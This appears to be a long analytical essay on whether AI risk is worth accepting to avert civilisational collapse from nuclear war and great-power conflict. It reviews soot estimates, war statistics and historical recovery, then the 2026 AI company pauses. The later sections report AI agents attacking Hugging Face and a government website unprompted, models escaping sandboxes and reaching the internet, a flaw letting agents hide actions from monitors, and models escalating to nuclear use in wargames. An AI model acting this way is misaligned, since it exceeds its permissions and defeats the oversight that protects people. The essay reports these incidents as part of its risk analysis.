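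According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The two-billion figure is for a large war between India and Pakistan. The smallest one that Xia and colleagues modelled would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, compared with 150 million tonnes for the American-Russian war, and about a quarter of a billion people would run out of food.

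More recent work estimates the effects of a given amount of soot. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, describes a University of Exeter simulation of a regional war in Eastern Europe. In it, 5 million tonnes of soot cool the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C on average in the first year, and by up to 5°C in parts of Russia and 4°C in parts of the United States. The disturbance lasts about six years. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) finds that ozone loss after a regional war would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, some of them decades later. These deaths would add very little to the number caused by famine.

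Both studies start by assuming the amount of soot, which is the main point in dispute.

### How much soot would rise?

Researchers largely agree that enough soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the world substantially, but they disagree about whether it would get there. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) explains that wind speed determines whether a large fire becomes a firestorm or a *conflagration*, which spreads with the wind and doesn't lift smoke nearly as high. The moisture in the air, the type of building and the condition of the rubble also matter. Modern cities may burn very differently from the wooden and brick ones that burned in the Second World War.

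In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory calculated that far less soot would rise than earlier studies had assumed. Critics pointed out that the team's detailed simulation placed the explosion over a country-club district of Atlanta, where there is less to burn than in a city centre. The team then used the smoke profile from that simulation to represent a much larger war. This is a serious objection to the low estimate. The high estimates have a similar problem, since many warheads would be aimed at missile silos and military bases, which may have little around them to burn. The National Academies ask for scenarios with a realistic mix of urban and other targets, and note that some earlier studies had a country fire its entire arsenal, when about half is more likely.

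*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) finds that scientists split mostly by employer. Those at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in making a first strike look survivable. Many of the university scientists hope their results will discourage one. These motives are a reason to check everyone's assumptions, but they aren't evidence about how high soot rises from a burning city. A UN panel plans to report in 2027.

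The National Academies sided with neither camp, concluding that uncertainty accumulates at every step and is especially large for the fires and for how people would respond. CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026) announces an October 2026 lecture at Stanford by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, one of the researchers behind the original nuclear winter work. In the announcement, Toon puts deaths from the explosions in the hundreds of millions, and deaths from environmental change and social breakdown at perhaps ten times as many. He too lists targets, fuel, smoke and rain among the things researchers still have to work out.

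### The chance of the scenario

Five billion deaths is the estimated toll of one particular war. The collapse argument depends on the chance of that war multiplied by the chance that it would cause a famine that severe, and the simulations provide only part of what is needed to estimate the second chance.

The nuclear specialists surveyed in 2024 gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. Suppose, for illustration, that half of such wars would be large enough to cause a global famine if the university scientists are right about soot, and that there is a 50% chance that they are right. The chance of a global famine by 2045 is then 1.25%. If the scientists are certainly right, it is 2.5%. If every such war would bring down civilisation, with or without a nuclear winter, the chance of collapse from nuclear war by 2045 is 5%.

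So the soot dispute matters a great deal for how bad a nuclear war would be, but only evidence that a war is nearly certain could make collapse nearly certain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026) warns that even a limited exchange could cause failures in food, water, power and finance far from any explosion. If that is right, more of the possible wars would end in collapse, which raises the estimate towards 5% but not above it.

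The specialists' 5% may be too low, because a hotter and hungrier world could fight more, an example of the combined threats that Kemp and colleagues discuss. Doubling the figure to allow for this gives 10% by 2045, and multiplying it by five gives 25%. The simulations provide no basis for going above 25%, because none of them models the decision to start a war.

### How many people would survive

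Even the famine after an American-Russian war would leave many people alive. If it killed five billion of today's roughly eight billion people, about three billion would survive. But Xia and colleagues used a smaller world population, and if the same share of people died today, over one billion would survive. Either way, roughly 60 to 80% of people would die, which counts as a collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, although it would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats.

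The famine estimates assume that countries stop trading food, and they leave out most of what people might do to replace their lost crops. *Nuclear war nuclear winter and the food system* argues that the longer-term effects depend crucially on how food systems adapt. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from resilient foods for the worst case of 150 million tonnes of soot, but warns that nobody knows how much industry, energy and trade would still be working. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* studies how New Zealand could feed itself from hardy crops without trade, and it does not count the milk powder and frozen meat awaiting export. New Zealand is an easy case because it is isolated and has a food surplus, but a few such countries would be enough to prevent extinction even if most of the Northern Hemisphere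 starved.

There is no comparable estimate of deaths from climate change, because the warming projections don't include an estimate of how many people would survive. Nothing in them suggests that the planet would become uninhabitable this century, so a climate-driven collapse would very probably leave survivors too, and perhaps more of them.

On the person-affecting view, a near-term nuclear famine would therefore have a severity ratio of about 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.8, with the pessimistic 5% chance of collapse by 2045, an AI risk of at most 4% would be worth accepting if AI completely removed the danger. Extending the same yearly danger to 2100 raises the limit to nearly 14%, before any reduction for people who will have died by then. On the impersonal view, both limits would be lower unless the survivors would probably never rebuild.

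## The historical record of great-power war, collapse and recovery

Simulations of nuclear war leave out how often leaders start wars and whether the survivors would rebuild. History offers some evidence on both, although no worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed.

### How often the great powers fight

Great powers have fought about two general wars per century over the past 500 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*. The count comes from the political scientist Jack Levy, who defines a general war as one that involves at least two-thirds of the great powers and causes more than 1,000 battle deaths per million people. At that rate, the chance of a general war is about 2% a year, or 64% over 50 years. Levy also compared seven studies of such wars, which average 1.5 wars per century, or a 53% chance over 50 years.

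Many people expect war much sooner. Cyprus Mail's *The polls predict war within five years, but that is not likely* (2026) describes polling in which 46% of Americans, 43% of British and French people and 40% of Germans thought a global war quite likely within five years. At 2% a year, the chance over five years is about 10%. The article calls these fears premature and points out that there has been no such war for 80 years.

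### Has war declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence has declined over the centuries. Several changes since 1945 could explain why the great powers have stopped fighting each other. Nuclear weapons make war between them close to suicidal. About half of all countries are now democracies, up from less than 10% in 1945, and democracies have almost never fought one another. War also disrupts trade, and world exports grew nearly thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014.

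But a long peace can also be luck. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this with a list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A war began every 1.9 years on average. The sizes of the larger wars follow a *power law*, meaning that most are fairly small and a very few are enormous. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, most people would be shorter than a cat and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

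Clauset simulated history under a constant danger of war by keeping the real starting dates, drawing each war's size at random from the recorded sizes, and repeating this many times. In these simulations, the chance of a stretch at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003 was 62%. In reality, wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterwards. The lower rate would have to last for about a century after 2003 to be distinguishable from luck by the usual statistical standard. If the danger is constant, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century.

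Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who studied conflicts over the past two thousand years, also report that the risk of violent conflict has not been falling, in a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). They find no memory in the gaps between the largest conflicts, so a long peace is not evidence that the next one is overdue or further away. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked for a long-term decline in war on many measures and found none, according to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University. He estimated that if wars continue at a rate of 50 a century, there is a 13% chance that a war in the next hundred years will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle.

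Clauset accepts that the danger may still have fallen, though not dramatically, and that 95 wars are too few for a powerful test. The list of wars may hide a decline, because it includes only 23 states in 1816, nearly all European, and so misses many early wars elsewhere. The result also depends on the measure. Pinker uses deaths per head, and dividing by a fast-growing population nearly always produces a decline. *Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) cites a 2018 analysis by Martelloni and colleagues that found war decreasing over time.

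The peace since 1945 is still some evidence that general war has become less likely. Someone might think it equally likely that the yearly risk of a general war is still 2% or that it fell to 0.4% after 1945. The chance of 81 years without a general war is 19% on the first view and 72% on the second, so the long peace should raise their confidence in the second view from 50% to 79%. The chance of a general war in the next 50 years would then be 28%. The 80,000 Hours article gives about 30% for the period to 2050, but that figure covers any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia or India on each side.

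### From war to collapse

Most great-power wars might not become nuclear wars. In March 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the median date of the next great-power war at 2048, with a 75% chance of one by 2088, and gave an 11% chance of a global thermonuclear war by 2070. If any global thermonuclear war would also be a great-power war, these forecasts imply that between 15% and 22% of great-power wars would become global thermonuclear wars.

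The table assumes that one in five general wars becomes a large-scale nuclear war, and that half of those nuclear wars end in collapse.

| Within 50 years | Risk still 2% a year | Risk has probably fallen |
|---|---|---|
| General war | 64% | 28% |
| Large nuclear war | 13% | 6% |
| Collapse | 6% | 3% |

The 13% is close to the nuclear specialists' forecast of about 0.25% a year, which comes to 12% over 50 years. But general wars are larger than most of the wars Metaculus users had in mind, so a larger share of them might become nuclear. If half did, the chance of collapse in the first column would be 16%.

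War alone can't make collapse 95% likely within 50 years if general wars occur at anything like the rate of the past five centuries. Even if every general war ended civilisation, the chance at that rate would be only 64%, and reaching 95% would take a general war about every 17 years, three times the historical rate.

A pessimist can reply that modern weapons make the past a poor guide. Genghis Khan's conquests took two decades to kill roughly a tenth of humanity, and a nuclear war could do that in hours. Engineered diseases could also turn a conventional war into a global disaster. Braumoeller's power law implies that each war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone, or 1.5% over 50 wars. 80,000 Hours considers this too high, because the model extrapolates to a war more than 100 times as deadly as any on record, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before then. It puts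 the chance of an existential catastrophe caused directly by war in the next century at 0.05 to 2%. Collapse is more likely than that, but these figures don't show that it is close to certain.

### Near-misses and missing observers

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane lost his way near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to protect him. He noticed his mistake and left Soviet airspace before the fighters met. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) counts at least a dozen times the world has come frighteningly close to nuclear war.

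A dozen near-misses in 81 years is about one every seven years. If each had a 10% chance of leading to war, the yearly risk would be 1.5% and the risk over 50 years just over 50%. If each had a 1% chance, the risk over 50 years would be 7%. The record of twelve escapes fits either figure but not a much higher one. At 22% each, the chance of escaping all twelve would have been only 5%. It is hard to judge how close each incident came to war. The U-2 affair could have started one only if the fighters had met, someone had fired, and both governments had then failed to stop the fighting.

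A peaceful record also has a more basic weakness as evidence, which philosophers call an *observation selection effect*. If a war in 1962 had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to study it, so people who look back will always find that humanity survived, whatever the odds were. This effect would make survival worthless as evidence about the risk of extinction.

Nuclear war is different because it would probably leave many survivors who could record it. Suppose that a past nuclear war would have reduced today's population to 30% of its actual size. If we ignore the selection effect, 81 years without such a war favour a yearly risk of 0.1% over one of 2% by 4.7 to 1. If we weight each possible history by the number of people in it, which is a disputed method, the ratio falls to 2.2 to 1, so the record is weaker evidence but still favours the lower risk. The selection effect matters much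 less for conventional wars and near-misses, because nearly everyone survives to record them.

### How states and societies end

In writing about history, "collapse" usually means something milder than it does in the collapse argument. *The risk of climate ruin* cites Joseph Tainter's definition, a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". A society could meet that definition without losing many people. Kemp's definition requires government, economy and population to all break down together, fairly quickly and for a long time.

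Kemp puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, using a database of more than 300 states. Empires of over a million square kilometres lasted 155 years on average. If states end at a constant rate, those averages imply a 14% chance that a given state ends within 50 years, and a 28% chance for a very large empire. But most of those endings were not societal collapses. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) explains that the end of a state can mean anything from a change of ruling elite to the loss of government, writing and much of the population.

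In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied statistical methods used to study human lifespans to hundreds of premodern states. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. A person's risk of death, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, inequality and growing complexity as possible causes, and think that these could still matter today. Even so, because the risk levels off, a state's old age gives no reason to expect it to fall within any particular decade.

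The simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* offers more support to pessimists. In it, rivals annex about 70% of states, and the rest collapse from within as their growing elites run out of opportunities. The largest empires all collapse from within, because few rivals can conquer them. A worldwide civilisation has no outside rivals. But the model describes farming societies, where wealth depends on land, whereas an industrial economy can create new positions for ambitious people.

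Global collapse would also require many states to fail together. The nearest precedent is the end of the Late Bronze Age, when a network of trading states that included Egypt, Mycenaean Greece and Babylonia collapsed in under a century from about 1200 BC. As far as Kemp can tell, nobody living through such collapses foresaw them. That is a reason to be wary when today's forecasters give low probabilities. But people have also wrongly predicted the end of civilisation many times.

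### What survivors lost and gained

Some people did better after their state collapsed. Kemp's main modern example is Somalia, which lost its central government in 1991 after two decades under a brutal dictator. Ten years later, deaths of mothers in childbirth had fallen by 30%, infant mortality by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%. Most of these measures also improved relative to neighbouring countries, although school enrolment and adult literacy got worse. In Egypt, after the Old Kingdom fell around 2181 BC, ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common, and nobles complained in writing that the poor now had beds.

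Officials and aristocrats wrote most ancient records and had the most to lose from collapse, so they probably exaggerated the misery it caused. The archaeological record also has gaps. People who leave a city for the countryside leave few traces, so archaeologists can't easily tell whether they moved or died.

Other survivors lost a great deal. A woman born in Roman Britain in AD 360 might have grown up in a prosperous market town with coins and bathhouses, and by sixty been living in a country with no large towns or currency. *Urban survival, population dynamics and historical transitions in Thessaloniki* estimates from skeletons that a twenty-year-old in the city could expect about 21 more years of life in the late Byzantine period, but fewer than 13 after it fell to the Ottomans in 1430. The samples do not fully represent the population, so these estimates are only suggestive.

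These cases have limited relevance to a modern collapse. Somalis could still buy medicine, telephones and food from a functioning world economy, and about 90% of the Roman Empire's people grew their own food. Today more than half of humanity lives in cities, and wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy. People might welcome the end of an oppressive government, but not if they lost fertiliser, fuel and transport at the same time.

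### Could survivors rebuild?

Societies have recovered from enormous losses. Collapse of Industrial Civilization (2025), a blog that discusses Kemp's work, recounts that the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population and that the survivors enjoyed higher wages. Paraguay may have lost a quarter of its people, including half its men, in the war of 1864 to 1870, but it survived as a country. The city of Rome shrank from about a million inhabitants to 30,000 and now has 2.8 million. But Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids near the Mississippi, was never rebuilt. It lost half its population within fifty years, and its people eventually abandoned both the city and the surrounding region.

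None of these disasters was global. For a worldwide catastrophe, the most detailed analysis comes from the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, who asked how many people would have to die before the resulting collapse led to extinction within about a generation. She considered three cases:

- If half of humanity died and roads, power lines and the climate were intact, she thought extinction exceedingly unlikely.
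- If 90% died and the survivors faced ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter, she thought it very unlikely.
- If 99.99% died, leaving about 800,000 people in similar conditions, she still thought it fairly unlikely.

In her best guess, extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people remain.

She argues that food stocks and other supplies left by the dead could keep a smaller population alive for between a year and a decade, which would give people time to learn to farm and fish. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Survivors would also be scattered, and humanity would die out only if every group did. If eight million survivors formed 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 3,000.

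That figure depends on the groups failing independently. If the survivors instead formed eight groups of a million, each with the same 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 92%, and a shared cause such as a lasting change in climate would have much the same effect. Rodriguez discusses this weakness, and also describes polar explorers who starved where local people lived well, which shows how little general intelligence helps without local knowledge. Her evidence for some steps comes from popular books, newspaper articles and interviews, and few other people have worked on the question. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* remarks that no university has a department that studies it.

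Surviving is also much easier than rebuilding, and this analysis leaves out the chance that technology would stagnate indefinitely. The philosopher William MacAskill, who advised Rodriguez on the project, considers that risk in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He expects civilisation to recover from even very large losses, because survivors would inherit domesticated crops, tools and books that earlier societies had to develop for themselves, though his main worry is whether they would have enough fuel.

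### The case that collapse would be permanent

The first industrial societies burned coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since mined much of it. Survivors of a collapse might need industrial machines to reach the remaining fuel, and need that fuel to build the machines. They could use charcoal, water power and scrap metal from the old cities, but these might support only a slow and partial recovery. No society is known to have industrialised without fossil fuels, but none has tried it with libraries of instructions and millions of tonnes of refined steel already available. Fuel depletion is therefore a good reason to expect a delayed recovery, but a weaker reason to expect that recovery would never happen.

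Nuclear weapons add a danger that survivors of earlier collapses never faced. The world has about 10,000 warheads, and governments or warlords who kept some could fight again while everyone was weak. A rebuilt civilisation would also face the dangers of nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and perhaps AI a second time.

Global interdependence makes a collapse worse. Some of the experts Rodriguez consulted thought that losing half the population, or even less, could bring down food, water and power systems everywhere, because modern supply chains have little slack. Rodriguez disagreed because she thought four billion survivors would probably keep those systems running somewhere. There is also some evidence that repeated crises slow recovery. According to Resilience, the Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest went through four crises between about AD 700 and 1285 and took longer to recover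 each time.

Society might be worse even after a complete material recovery. Democracy and the abolition of slavery arose under particular conditions, and people who had lived through decades of famine and violence might prefer strong rulers and distrust outsiders. The 80,000 Hours article warns that a war no larger than the Second World War could reshape international institutions for a very long time. However, it is uncertain whether such changes would be for the worse. Kemp regards most past states as systems of domination, so on his account some collapses gave people a chance to live more freely.

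### The resulting severity ratios

On the impersonal view, suppose the lost future has a value of 1 and a collapse without recovery counts as a total loss. The severity ratio s is then 1 − rv, where r is the chance of recovery and v is the value of the recovered future. None of the people discussed here has given all the numbers, so the table uses illustrative ones.

| Position | Chance of recovery | Value of recovered future | s |
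|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery nearly certain and complete | 95% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Recovery likely, with somewhat worse values | 90% | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Even odds, because of fuel and further wars | 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Collapse almost always permanent | 10% | 0.8 | 0.92 |

History and Rodriguez's analysis fit the first two rows best, but past societies that recovered usually had intact neighbours, and survival doesn't guarantee rebuilding. The third row is reasonable for someone who takes fuel depletion and nuclear weapons seriously. The fourth requires near-certainty that survivors would fail for thousands of years, which the evidence does not come close to supporting. Someone who gives the second row a 60% chance and the first and third 20% each would get an average s of about 0.24. At that value, AI that removed the whole 6% risk of collapse through war would justify accepting an AI risk of about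 1.5%.

The prospects of recovery hardly matter on the person-affecting view, because rebuilding would take longer than most survivors would live. The quality of the survivors' lives does matter. The s of 0.6 to 0.8 for a near-term nuclear famine is based only on deaths. If the survivors' remaining lives were also half as good as they would otherwise have been, s would rise to between 0.8 and 0.9.

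## What AI and its developers have done so far

How much AI risk is worth accepting also depends on efficacy, the proportion by which AI would reduce the probability of collapse. Nobody can test the efficacy of superintelligence yet, but less capable AI has already had several years to affect emissions and relations between states. Its developers also had several chances to slow down in 2026, and their choices are evidence of whether waiting for safer AI is realistic.

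### Electricity used and emissions avoided

AI's clearest effect on the climate so far comes from the electricity it uses. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now. Both totals include non-AI work, such as storing files and streaming video.

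The agency put the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, rising to between 300 and 500 million by 2035. It also estimated that if factories, vehicles and buildings widely adopted existing AI applications, they would avoid about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, or 5% of emissions from energy. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gave a higher estimate of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year from using AI in electricity, food and road transport.

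These figures suggest that AI could avoid several times the emissions it causes, but the savings are less certain than the emissions. Data centres already use the electricity, though the exact amount is partly modelled because many companies don't publish it. The large savings are projections from scenarios that assume people will adopt the applications and won't respond to cheaper energy and transport by using more of both. The IEA warned that nothing then under way would ensure adoption on that scale.

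Even if AI delivers these savings, they are small compared with the problem. If AI saved 1.1 billion tonnes a year for 50 years, after subtracting the data centres' own emissions, the total would be less than a year and a half of the world's present emissions and would lower peak warming by about 0.03°C. The estimates from Stern and colleagues would lower it by about 0.1°C. Current policies are expected to add about 1.4°C to today's warming by 2100, so AI would prevent roughly 2% to 10% of that.

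These savings also come from applications that already exist or could soon, so they are part of the baseline. They are a reason to use today's AI in power grids and factories, but not to build a superintelligence, which would have to achieve something that ordinary software could not.

### Whether the obstacle is technology or politics

A superintelligence might design cheap fusion reactors or a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. How much that would help depends on what limits emission cuts now.

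Much of the obstacle is political. If governments met their own net-zero targets, they would avoid about 0.7°C of warming, half of the further warming expected by 2100. The United States left the Paris accord even though engineering had improved. Solar and wind are already among the cheapest sources of new electricity in much of the world, but they need power lines, permits and the consent of people who earn their living from fossil fuels.

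The other half is harder to blame on politicians. Steel, cement and long-distance flight still lack cheap, clean substitutes, and nobody knows how to remove hundreds of billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide affordably. Technology can also change politics, because governments can keep a promise much more easily when it costs little. Defenders of the gamble can reasonably expect a superintelligence to do more for the climate than today's AI does, but they can't treat its efficacy as close to 1 merely because it would be very good at engineering.

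### AI and the risk of war

AI could make war less likely by helping governments interpret warnings correctly. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Better software might have prevented the alarm, but software that responded to it without waiting for Petrov might have started a nuclear war.

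There is some experimental evidence for the second danger. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put AI models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A game played by models from 2023 is weak evidence of what generals would do with the models of 2026, but it does give governments a reason to keep people in charge of such decisions.

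Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". But neither country can easily check the other's software, and an officer with five minutes to decide may approve whatever the machine recommends.

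The Shenzhen meeting followed an agreement in September to hold regular talks about AI and set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American government calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

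A channel for incidents could be useful very soon. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists an attempt by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI, noticed that the attempt resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but could not confidently say whose agents these were. In a crisis between nuclear powers, a government might mistake such an attack for its enemy's first move.

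This cooperation is a benefit, but it mostly addresses dangers that AI has created. The two countries also disagree about AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly summit that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

The effect on efficacy depends on how long the race to build a superintelligence lasts. Suppose that the risk of a general war is 2% a year, that it doubles during a ten-year race, and that the finished AI then cuts it to 1%. The chance of a general war over 50 years falls from 64% to 56%, so AI has removed about 13% of the danger, even though the annual risk ends at half its original level. If the race took twenty years, the chance would rise to 67% and efficacy would be negative. Nobody has measured how much a race would raise the risk or how much the finished AI would lower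 it, and no evidence from today's AI shows that the later benefit would be as large as this example assumes.

### The pauses of 2026

The case for accepting a high risk of AI catastrophe also depends on waiting being impossible or useless. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a pause possible, though they did not call for a pause. They wanted this effort because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

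That month, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The incident helped to persuade Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the industry should slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace.

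The companies have since held back some of their own work, and had begun to do so before the essay appeared.

| Company and month | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
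| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its *sandbox*, a closed-off environment for running software safely. The second pause came after another research model gained limited access to the internet. At the end of September, OpenAI also stopped the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

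WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the start of training from November to January and may extend the delay. The delay was not a response to any particular incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable, but it can use the new model for safety research immediately.

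Sceptics have good reasons to be unimpressed by the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. The company had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, well before it publicly presented the delay as safety leadership. Meanwhile it kept releasing products, including a major model ten days after Amodei's first essay. The commentary accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

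The delays are also too short to change much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The rest of the company's research continues during the delay. Keeping to the 14-day rule throughout would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all office work by about four weeks.

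### Who is preventing a longer wait

By the end of November the companies were asking for compulsory limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of most office work by up to five. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders control.

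The US government is against such limits. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but there were still no new laws by early December, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who helps lead the president's council on science and technology, accuses Amodei of seeking rules that only large companies can afford.

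Amodei answers that the law should cover only the companies at the frontier, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains. This deals with most of Sacks's complaint, but it leaves out smaller models that people can download and alter, which safety campaigners also fear. Sacks could still be right that the large companies expect to gain from regulation, which would be a reason to examine their proposals closely but wouldn't reduce the danger.

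China is a more serious obstacle. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a delay of a year or two could use up the whole lead. He thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, and he wants to keep chip export controls while seeking agreement with China on safety. Lifland, by contrast, expects that making the risk very small will take many years, longer than a lead of that size could provide. He therefore wants the United States to pause at once to signal seriousness, then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

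The year's events don't settle which of them is right. Xi told Trump that AI should remain under human control, and China has agreed to talks, but neither the statement nor the agreement commits China to slowing down. The United States has not made a serious offer that would show what China would accept.

Bach's claim that restraint never spreads now looks too strong. Two rival companies each held back work without waiting for the other, and OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic's share price rose nearly 16% on the day it announced its delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove investors welcomed the news, but the announcement clearly didn't ruin the company.

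The evidence so far also counts against Bach's hope that capable AI would help people act together. The heads of the AI companies have the most capable systems in the world and have publicly described the danger they expect, yet by December they had made no binding agreement. They may need governments to make one possible, as Amodei argues. If so, a superintelligence that only gave good advice might leave much of the danger of collapse in place.

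### Does time make AI safer?

The case for waiting depends largely on k, the yearly rate at which research lowers the AI risk in Binder's model. Amodei's claim about an extra year or two implies a high k. If his "greatly reduce" means halving the risk in two years, k is about 35% a year. Even someone who thinks a collapse as bad as extinction is 95% likely within 50 years should then wait until the AI risk has fallen to about 15%. If the risk is 25% today, that takes about a year and a half.

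Lifland's view implies a lower k but not necessarily a shorter wait. If the AI risk is 50% and halves only every five years, the same pessimist should wait nearly four years, and someone who puts the background hazard at 0.1% a year should wait about 30. Amodei and Lifland therefore both give most people a reason to wait, and they disagree mainly about how long.

The pauses give some direct evidence that k is above zero. During its 11-day pause in September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They found unknown software flaws and several ways out, which the company says it fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic has found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems and is moving over a hundred more people into safety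 work. Researchers could not have found these flaws by thinking about AI in the abstract, which supports Amodei's point that today's models are worth studying.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Weeks before the September escape, OpenAI had paused training and moved resources to safety because of an earlier escape. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has repaired the monitoring and other safeguards on its products, but that the two groups have not verified the repairs. OpenAI also says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

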